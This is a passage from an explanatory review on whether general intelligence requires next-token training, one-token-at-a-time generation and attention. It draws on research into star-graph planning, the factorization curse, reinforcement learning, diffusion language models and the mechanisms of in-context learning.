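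Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models memorised the first steps of the training examples and reached perfect training accuracy. On new graphs they picked an arm at random and followed it to the end, so their accuracy was about 1/*d* for *d* arms. The failure isn't specific to transformers, since it occurred in Mamba, a recurrent design that doesn't use attention, as well as in GPT-2 and a small transformer trained from scratch. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced a random first step on the models, nearly all of them followed that arm faithfully, whether or not it led to the goal.

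Training the same networks to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, largely solved the problem. The networks could therefore learn the backward method, but the order of the training targets had stopped them from doing so. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats it as an open question whether teacher forcing could ever teach the task in its original order, though *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found only chance-level accuracy.

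### Predicting further ahead

If seeing the earlier answer tokens during training causes the failure, hiding them should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried "teacherless" training, which replaces those tokens with blanks, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked only on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start. On most graphs, the model couldn't even fit its training data.

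Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, compared this with two other methods. One adds extra outputs so that the model predicts the next three tokens at every position. Their own method, Semformer, inserts a few planning tokens before the answer and trains the model to predict a compressed summary of the entire answer from them. These are some of their results with the large version of GPT-2:

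| Graph | Random choice of arm | Next token only | Teacherless | Next three tokens | Semformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 20 nodes each | 50% | 49.2% | 1.7% | 51.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 20 nodes each | 20% | 20.1% | 97.8% | 19.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 arms, 20 nodes each | 10% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 99.6% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes each | 5% | 4.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 30 arms, 5 nodes each | 3.3% | 3.0% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 100.0% |

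Predicting three tokens ahead succeeded on only one of the eight graphs tested. Short arms probably help, because three tokens from the start of a five-node path nearly reach the goal, but that doesn't explain the failure with thirty arms of the same length. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) likewise found that predicting four tokens at once failed on a graph with five arms of length five, while training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) got better results on star graphs by having the network predict its own next internal state.

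In Yin and colleagues' tests, adding planning tokens without giving them anything to predict left accuracy at chance. So extra computation alone was not enough, and the model needed a training target that depends on the end of the answer. But when Semformer was trained on 20 arms, it scored only 2.8% on 25 arms.

The star graph is a task that a model can fail to learn however much next-token training it gets. It is weaker evidence about large language models, whose training text is far more varied and often includes the working as well as the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on novels causes a similar failure, because an author may plan a backstory to make the ending work and then put it before the ending, but they haven't tested this.

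### The factorization curse

Order also matters for recalling facts. A model trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" can learn to name the country when given the city, yet fail to name the city when given the country. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) traces this failure to how next-token training uses the chain rule of probability. For two tokens, P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) and P(*x*₂) × P(*x*₁ | *x*₂) are equal for any true distribution. Next-token training fits only the terms in the first product, and nothing forces the network's estimates for the second to agree with them. A model has the factorization curse when it does well in the order it was trained on and badly in another.

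In their simplest test, models learned pairs of made-up keys and values. Next-token training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key. Adding a reversed copy of every sequence didn't help, because it also reversed the tokens inside each name. What worked was hiding a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and predicting them from the rest. This gave 100% in both directions. It also solved a two-arm star graph perfectly, where next-token training scored 50%. (The method is a form of diffusion language model.)

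The advantage shrank on more realistic material. When Kitouni and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia passages, the models trained with random masking answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for next-token training, but they did worse on forward questions, at 11% compared with 14%. Predicting any token from any others is harder to learn, and guessing the last word of a novel from a few scattered pages may be nearly hopeless. Left-to-right prediction may succeed partly because it is easier to learn, which would be a practical advantage. These experiments are good evidence that it isn't a computational requirement, at least on small tasks. But all the alternatives still train the network to predict something about text, so they don't show that a system could do without prediction altogether.

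### What training by reward adds

Reinforcement learning (RL), the reward training that follows pretraining, is a larger departure, because the model has no correct text to copy. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

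Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such problems contribute no reward signal, so the model learns nothing from them, even though they are the ones it most needs to learn.

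RL on language models starts from a pretrained model because pretraining makes right answers common enough to reward. A network choosing at random from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so some such stage seems necessary in practice. Researchers disagree about whether RL then adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@*k* for a large *k* is meant to show what the model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL versions scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the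 tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

A later experiment suggests that RL may need to change very little in a model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, on which RL had raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This substitution recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's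 usual opening, recovered 35% by itself.

Those few tokens still matter, and the base model doesn't easily find them on its own. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported that sampling from a base model in a way that favours answers to which it already assigns high probability nearly matched RL on some tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tried this method, it helped a little on easier problems and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The usual description of RL as "sharpening" is therefore too simple.

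The best evidence that RL can add abilities comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so no model could have seen it in training. On one family of puzzles, their starting model solved nothing in 128 attempts, and RL with a pass/fail reward did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before returning to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

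Sun and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a strict claim that RL can never get past the starting model. But a score of zero in 128 attempts doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the ability, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 128 about 99% of the time. If unlimited attempts were allowed, no ability would ever count as new, since a language model in principle gives some probability to every possible answer and would eventually produce them all. RL can be said to add an ability when it turns a solution the model almost never finds into one it finds often enough to be useful, as it did here.

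Ordinary RL does that less often. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected school-level problems that small open models couldn't solve in 1,024 attempts. RL-trained versions solved between 5% and 21% of the problems their own starting models had failed. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while their own method raised it by 9.8. Their method also trains the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model, so the gain can't be attributed to reward alone. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), mixing in easier problems allowed RL to train a model, without a teacher, to solve a task on which it had at first received no reward.

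Results on combining skills are also mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they mostly failed on problems that needed two at once. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved larger puzzles with forms of solution they hadn't met before.

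A controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), may reconcile much of this. In it, RL produced real gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard but just within the model's reach. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they are weak evidence about what much larger RL runs can do.

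Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning expands its abilities more dependably than RL does. In the *MATH-Beyond* tests, two models trained this way solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base versions had failed, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison with RL. This training is itself next-token prediction with teacher forcing. But someone has to produce the reasoning first, and if the stronger model learned to reason through RL, its reasoning is partly a result of reward.

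### Learners that never had this objective

Game-playing systems show that training on reward can work without any text to imitate. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human. It could start with no skill because when two equally bad players meet, one of them usually wins, which gives the system a signal to learn from. Hard mathematics problems don't provide that signal to a beginner. Such systems refute the claim that superhuman skill requires imitating people but, like Stockfish, they are too narrow to show whether general intelligence requires it.

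General intelligence doesn't require excellent next-token prediction, because humans are generally intelligent and aren't very good at it. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues in which language models beat humans at predicting the next token of web text, perhaps partly because the models store more facts. Nobody trains children to predict the next word across a trillion words of text, either. Children do hear a great deal of language, but they also learn by looking, handling things, and finding out what happens when they act. Other animals learn a fair range of skills with no text at all.

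Brains may also learn by predicting, with sights and sounds in place of tokens. But a defender who cites this replaces next-token prediction with a much broader requirement that many other training methods would meet. A better defense is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain a child starts with, and an engineer who wants to do without text prediction has to find some other practical starting point.

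## Generating text one token at a time

A network trained by next-token prediction can generate text in more than one way. The usual way is autoregressive generation, in which the software adds one token at a time and never revises earlier ones. Some critics hold that this procedure must fail on long answers, so a general intelligence would need a different one. Others are tempted to conclude from the success of autoregressive models that a machine can't reach this level of ability any other way. Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once, are the main test of both claims.

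### The argument that errors compound

"Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed," Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a seminar at New York University in September 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports the reasoning on LeCun's slides. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and no later token can undo one, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

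P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If the chance of error per token, *e*, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.999^1,000 chance of being correct, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign would help, and favours systems that learn to predict the world from sensory data.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points to three assumptions behind it: the error rate *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error. The last assumption fails in a model that checks its work. If the model repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors drops from 0.001 to 0.00001 per token, and a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%.

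Miranda also describes a process in which the model leaves the right track with probability *e* at each token and, once off it, returns with probability *r*. Its chance of being on track approaches *r* / (*e* + *r*) as the answer gets longer. With *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.1, that is again about 99%.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) allows a rough test of the formula, because it gives scores for Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with about 25 billion weights, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the average length of the model's output on seven benchmarks from 1,816 tokens to 7,207. If each token had a 0.001 chance of an unrecoverable error, the chance of a correct answer would have fallen from about 16% to less than 0.1%. Instead, scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including from 80.0% to 88.3% on the AIME mathematics problems. A smaller *e* wouldn't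 make the formula fit these results, because with any fixed *e* a longer output can only lower the chance of success.

### What is left of the argument

If repair always misses some errors, it only slows the decay in the chance of success. At 0.00001 lasting errors per token, that chance is back down to 37% at 100,000 tokens. A long job therefore needs better checking than a short one, and good checks aren't always available. A coding agent can run its tests, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step, but no program can reliably detect that a model has misjudged someone's motives in a history essay.

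Errors may also make further errors more likely, because teacher forcing gives a model little training in continuing from its own mistakes. Reward training helps because it trains the model on its own attempts, including those that go wrong and recover. But if most errors fall in a few hard answers, more of the other answers are error-free than the formula predicts.

Another weakness of autoregressive models is that they can correct a token only by writing more. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a prompt that asked Gemma 4 for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The model began with −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and added a correction. A person who reads to the end gets the right answer, but a program that takes the first number doesn't. The problem arose because the model committed to an answer early, so letting it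 reason first would probably have avoided it. An agent that can edit a file before handing it over could also fix the answer there.

The formula applies to any system that produces its output piece by piece, in any order, and can't correct mistakes. A different kind of generator helps only if it leaves fewer errors uncorrected.

### How a diffusion language model works

The best-documented example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch. Each training step starts with a piece of ordinary text and a masking rate *t*, which the software draws at random between 0 and 1. The software then replaces each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability *t*. The network is a transformer that can attend in both directions, so it sees the surviving tokens before and after each gap, and it predicts all the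 missing tokens at once. The loss counts only the masked positions:

Loss = −(1/*t*) × Σ log P(missing token | partly masked text)

The factor 1/*t* compensates for the number of gaps, which grows with *t*. A 4,000-token text has about 400 gaps when *t* is 0.1 and about 3,600 when *t* is 0.9, so the loss multiplies each error by 10 in the first case and by about 1.1 in the second. With this weighting, the average loss is an upper bound on −log P(text), which next-token training minimises directly. Training to fill gaps at every masking rate allows the model to write a whole text from nothing.

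To generate an answer, the software places a row of masks after the prompt. Suppose there are eight masks and four steps. At the first step, the network predicts all eight tokens. The software keeps the two predictions with the highest confidence and masks the other six again. At the second step, the network predicts those six given the two kept tokens, and the software keeps two more. After four steps, no masks remain. The kept tokens can be anywhere in the answer, so the software may fill in the end before the middle.

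Filling several positions in one step creates an error that autoregressive models avoid. Suppose "red sunset" and "blue moon" are equally good ways to fill two gaps. If a model chooses the two words independently, half the results will be "red moon" or "blue sunset". An autoregressive model chooses the noun based on the adjective it has already written. A diffusion model can also do this by filling one position per step, but then it needs as many steps as there are tokens and loses its main advantage, speed.

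*Sumi* (2026), which describes another diffusion model trained from scratch, measures how accuracy changes as the model finalizes more tokens per step, using 30 questions per task. On two coding tests, accuracy barely changed with up to four tokens per step. On school arithmetic problems, where each line depends on the one before, it dropped with just two.

Sumi starts from random tokens instead of masks, which lets the model change any token again later. DiffusionGemma, the diffusion version of Gemma 4, works the same way. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens, keeps its most confident predictions, replaces the rest with new random tokens and repeats, usually about 12 times. When it solved the −25 problem, the top prediction for the first position was −1 at an early step, then −15, and settled on −25 as the reasoning later in the block developed.

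Revision of this kind has had only modest benefits so far, though it looks like an answer to LeCun. *Sumi* reports that giving its model extra steps just for revision changed one of 30 arithmetic answers and no coding answers. DiffusionGemma writes its blocks from left to right and can't revise a finished block. A 7,000-token answer takes 28 blocks, each depending on all the earlier ones, so errors can still build up from block to block.

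### Models trained from scratch

The clearest evidence about what left-to-right generation contributes comes from a diffusion model that has never had an autoregressive stage. Nie and colleagues compared one such model, LLaDA, with Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA3 on 15 trillion. With a few worked examples in the prompt, LLaDA scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.4% for LLaMA3, and 70.7% against 53.1% on school arithmetic. It scored lower than LLaMA3 on commonsense tests and on one of two standard coding tests, and about the same on the other. These results don't isolate how much the worked examples helped, but they show a diffusion model using the kind of prompt that in-context learning depends on.

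After further training on 4.5 million pairs of instructions and responses, LLaDA could also hold a conversation. When asked, it quoted the opening of a Robert Frost poem, translated it into Chinese and then German, and wrote a poem in which every part began with C.

Differences in training data make the comparison with LLaMA3 hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues also trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's own data, and across six tasks the two kinds improved at a similar rate as computing power increased. The models with 1 billion weights also had identical architectures. An earlier study had found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to reach the same likelihood (the probability a model gives to real text). Nie and colleagues reply that likelihood predicts task performance only indirectly, and that the diffusion loss gives only a bound on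 it. Their results support this reply at the scale they tested, but they lacked the resources to train a matching autoregressive model for the largest LLaDA.

LLaDA is also less prone to the "reversal curse", the failure to recall a fact in the reverse of its order in the training data. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it produced the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4%. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's gap is smaller partly because it is far worse at producing the next line.

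*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, June 2026) presented iLLaDA, which has about the same number of weights and was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, while Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, averaged 63.3%. The lead is too small to mean much, especially as a scoring rule chosen for iLLaDA added 0.6 points on one benchmark and 2.3 on another. The near-equal result is still impressive, because Qwen2.5 had trained on 18 trillion tokens.

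After instruction training, iLLaDA fell behind its Qwen2.5 counterpart, averaging 67.1% on seven benchmarks against 77.1%, with the largest difference in mathematics and code. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 received. This is plausible, but confirming it would require giving iLLaDA the same training. The Qwen2.5 model is also small and dates from 2024, so matching it would still leave iLLaDA far behind the best models of 2026.

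These models are good evidence that in-context learning and instruction following do not depend on producing one token at a time. They are weaker evidence that these abilities need no left-to-right order at all, because iLLaDA and DiffusionGemma both write long answers in successive blocks.

### Models converted from autoregressive ones

Most large diffusion models start from the weights of a trained autoregressive model, because training from scratch is expensive. *BYOD* (2026), which presents a cheap conversion method, estimates that LLaDA's training run cost about $675,000 in rented computing. Google DeepMind converted Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma with less than 10% of the training tokens that the original had needed.

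A converted model can't show that an ability arises without autoregressive training, since the ability may come from its parent. It can show what happens to the ability when the method of generation changes. DiffusionGemma is especially useful for this because the same weights can also generate text autoregressively:

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4, the original |
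|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| BigBench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 47.6% | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Generating one token at a time scored higher than diffusion on 19 of the 20 benchmarks in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. This doesn't prove that diffusion is inherently worse, because the network had spent most of its training as an autoregressive model and the last stage of the conversion deliberately traded quality for fewer steps. Google DeepMind's team also lists the short fine-tuning period and design choices inherited from Gemma 4 as possible causes.

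LLaDA2.0, released in late 2025, extended conversion to a model with 100 billion weights. Its successor, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, scored 68.7% on GPQA Diamond in Google DeepMind's tests, lower than the much smaller DiffusionGemma. But in the same tests it scored 80.0% on AIME and only 45.0% on school arithmetic, which is far easier, so there was probably a measurement error.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a family of models that can likewise switch between the two methods. Its 8-billion-weight version produces six times as many tokens per forward pass as the autoregressive Qwen3 8B, with comparable or better accuracy on general benchmarks. Conversion therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy much, at least compared with another small model.

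### Mercury 3 and the strongest models

The most capable diffusion models come from Inception, a company in California. In Google DeepMind's tests, its Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on AIME 2026, with 91.7%, and on LiveCodeBench, with 79.4%, but scored seven points lower than Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives the next version an Intelligence Index of 12 on its *Mercury 2.5* page, just under the median of 13 for models at a similar price.

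Mercury 3 followed in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes it as more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and reports a speed of 1,068 tokens per second. It outperformed GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the company's own benchmark tests. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, calls it comparable to those two models but much faster (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*).

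Luna and Haiku are the fast, cheap models in their makers' ranges, so beating them doesn't show that Mercury 3 matches the strongest autoregressive models. The closest evidence comes from a customer's test on 50 web-navigation tasks. Mercury 3 completed half of them and did significantly better than GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that the customer counts as a frontier model. But 50 tasks in one company's harness are too few to show that Mercury 3 matches frontier models in general. Inception also doesn't say whether it trained Mercury 3 from scratch, so the model's results can't show what autoregressive training contributes.

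No diffusion model has yet matched the strongest autoregressive models across a broad range of tasks. In the terms used earlier, autoregressive generation may be required in practice for the highest level of ability reached so far, but there is no sign that computation requires it. Much of the gap may exist because the great majority of money and effort has gone to autoregressive models. Diffusion may have an advantage where text is scarce. Nie, Min and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which it outperformed autoregressive training when both reused a limited dataset many times.

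### Faster generation from the same distribution

Speed is the main commercial reason to replace autoregressive generation, and Uno, a model from September 2026, weakens that reason. To build Uno, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, 2026) froze an ordinary autoregressive model with 8 billion weights and trained a small set of extra weights to draft several tokens at once by diffusion. The original weights then check the whole draft in a single forward pass, which is possible because all the drafted tokens are already available.

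The check compares the probabilities that the draft and the autoregressive model give each token. Suppose the draft gave "red" a probability of 0.8 and the autoregressive model gives it 0.4. The software keeps "red" with probability 0.4/0.8, or half the time, so "red" appears in the text with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which matches the autoregressive model. If the autoregressive probability is higher, the software always keeps the token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft had made too unlikely. The finished text has exactly the same probabilities as if the model had written one token at a time, but it arrives about 2.2 times as fast for a single user and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once.

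Uno beat both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 in agentic tool use, coding and reasoning over long documents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Uno scored 68.4% and DiffusionGemma scored 18.7%. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test Mercury 3, which came out a month later.

This isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. Uno's autoregressive weights were trained on about 23 trillion tokens of private data, and differences in training could explain much of the gap. DiffusionGemma's total size is also misleading, because it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25 billion weights for each token, about half as many as Uno. Uno does show that a model can produce several tokens per step while keeping the autoregressive distribution. A model therefore doesn't need to run its network once for every token, even if it should behave exactly as if it did.

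The best-matched comparison is at a smaller scale. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Vogt and Mandt, 2026) adds hidden variables that coordinate the tokens produced in one pass, which directly addresses the "red moon" problem. Its model of 1.3 billion weights matched or exceeded an identically trained autoregressive model in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and ran 2.3 to 5.7 times as fast. One of the two terms in its training loss is the ordinary autoregressive loss, so the method still relies on next-token prediction even though it no longer generates tokens one at a time.

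## In-context learning and the attention mechanism

In-context learning also occurs in diffusion models such as LLaDA, but LLaDA is a transformer too, so the ability might come from attention. People often conflate the claim that a general intelligence needs in-context learning with the claim that in-context learning needs attention.

Suppose someone makes up three words and types:

torv = 4, mesk = 9, plim = 2, mesk =

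A language model will very probably continue with 9, although nothing in its training linked that number to "mesk". Now suppose the prompt is:

2 → 7, 5 → 16, 3 → 10, 6 →

The answer is 19, which does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to work out the rule (multiply by three and add one) from the examples. For the first prompt, it only has to look something up. Its weights stay the same in both cases, and researchers have an explanation for each.

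### Finding an earlier match

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that could solve the "mesk" prompt. If we ignore the equals signs, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position holding 9 also carries the information "after mesk". When the model reaches the second "mesk", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position with that information and raises the probability of 9. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

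Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that the model's ability to use its context improves sharply at the same time. One-layer transformers, which can't form induction heads, don't show this sharp improvement. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads form also shifts when the improvement occurs, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

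They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a more familiar measure, accuracy on a new question after ten worked examples, and got a different answer. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task (for instance, that the prompt asks for opposites). Adding that output while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it perform the task.

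In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, removing function vector heads reduced accuracy the most. Some heads are of both types, so Yin and Steinhardt also tested removing only the induction heads that weren't among the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models.

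Induction heads may still be a necessary stage in training, because many function vector heads started out as induction heads. They also matter a great deal for some tasks. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed them all, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted invented sequences only at chance level, though a model with 3 billion weights still did somewhat better. "In-context learning" evidently covers several abilities that rely on different parts of the network.

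### Fitting a rule

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer only on problems like the second prompt. Each problem had a new rule, which multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and added the results. Twenty examples determine such a rule exactly, so least squares, the standard method, makes no error once it has 20. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of about 1.

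The transformer must have encoded some general method for fitting linear rules, because it can't have been using the closest rule from its training. It was trained on 32 million rules, and even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2.

Nobody has settled what that method is. A popular proposal is that the layers perform steps of gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, on the examples in the prompt. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that much of the analysis behind this proposal used simplified attention, and that a network able to represent an algorithm may still fail to learn it. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small transformers that computed the answer directly, mainly through layer normalisation.

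A Bayesian account of in-context learning describes which prediction the model should make, not the mechanism that produces it. According to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), a model trained on coherent documents has to infer the hidden theme of each document to predict how it continues. A prompt made up of examples also has a hidden theme, the task, which the model infers in the same way.

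This suggests the model may only recognise tasks it already knows. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested for this using tasks that included drawing coloured balls from urns. Suppose a model is trained on just two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and is then shown 100 draws from a new urn, 60 of them red. A predictor that considers only the familiar urns will identify the new urn as the first one and give the next ball a 90% chance of being red, whereas one that allows for any mixture will give it about 60%.

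Transformers trained on few urns acted like the first predictor, and those trained on many acted like the second. At intermediate numbers, they generalised at first, then shifted to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in training between fitting the data and keeping the solution simple, since memorising a long list of urns is complicated. A transformer therefore needs enough variety in its training, as well as attention, to learn new tasks from its context.

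### Why a general system might need it

The argument that general intelligence requires in-context learning begins with the fact that no training set covers everything. A new employee hears that the company's financial year begins in October and has to apply this in the next sentence of the conversation. A system that had to wait for a training run would be useless there. Such situations arise in every field, so the system would fail at a very wide range of tasks. On this argument, a general intelligence must be able to improve at a task from what it has just read or seen.

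That conclusion is hard to dispute. Chollet's definition of intelligence and Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist both include learning within a task, so both require it by definition. Even if training became so broad that every "new" task was a mixture of old ones, a system would still have to recognize which mixture it faced from the evidence at hand, and that is already a kind of learning.

Garg and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it may seem that current models can do this for truly unfamiliar tasks, because their transformer was trained on linear rules and its main test used only other linear rules. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is more convincing, because the model had to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing.

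Part of the definition of in-context learning is that the weights stay fixed while the system adapts. The new employee's situation requires only that the system adapt quickly, so the argument doesn't establish that the weights must stay fixed. Attention isn't part of the argument either.

### Learning in context without attention

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) compared 13 architectures in *Is Attention Required for ICL?* Two were transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks or state-space models, which read a text in order and store information from it in a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. Mamba is the best-known state-space model. Two were convolutional networks, which combine each token with a fixed number of neighbours.

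All 13 designs learned the easiest versions of three tasks from examples in the prompt: recalling pairs (as in the "mesk" prompt), fitting linear rules, and sorting points into classes. In-context learning is therefore possible without attention. On the hardest linear problems, Mamba and RetNet, another attention-free design, matched both the transformers and the standard statistical method when given 31 examples, the most they had seen in training. With many more examples, performance usually got worse, including for the transformers.

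The weaker architectures often succeeded in only a few training runs. In one experiment, the models could classify images either by memorising them during training or by using labelled examples in the prompt. RetNet learned to use the prompt in only 2 of 108 runs. The models for the three basic tasks were also tiny, with about half a million weights or fewer. When Lee and colleagues tried somewhat larger models on a simple task in English, accuracy soon levelled off, and they doubt that the gains involved real learning.

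Even simpler networks, such as multilayer perceptrons, can learn in context. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers that multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and apply a simple nonlinear function. It takes in the whole prompt at once, without attention or a state that it updates as it reads. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that with enough computation, both perceptrons and transformers came close to the lowest possible error on linear rules. On tests of relational reasoning from psychology, such as picking the odd one out, perceptrons did better than transformers while using less computation.

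A plain perceptron failed completely at fitting linear rules when the prompt contained more than 26 examples. The MLP-Mixer, a variant that alternates between mixing information across positions and processing each position, did not have this problem. These results refute the claim that only attention can support in-context learning, but they do not show that a perceptron could learn from an ordinary conversation, because all the tasks use lists of numbers in a fixed format.

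Differences between architectures appear when the task is closer to language. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models strings from randomly generated artificial languages and had them predict further strings from the same language. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional models, even where the models had performed about equally on simpler tasks. The transformers had developed attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the last several tokens, not just the last one, and look at what followed. Building such heads into the other architectures improved them. In models with 340 million weights, it also reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts, by up to 6.7% on ordinary text.

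### What attention is better and worse at

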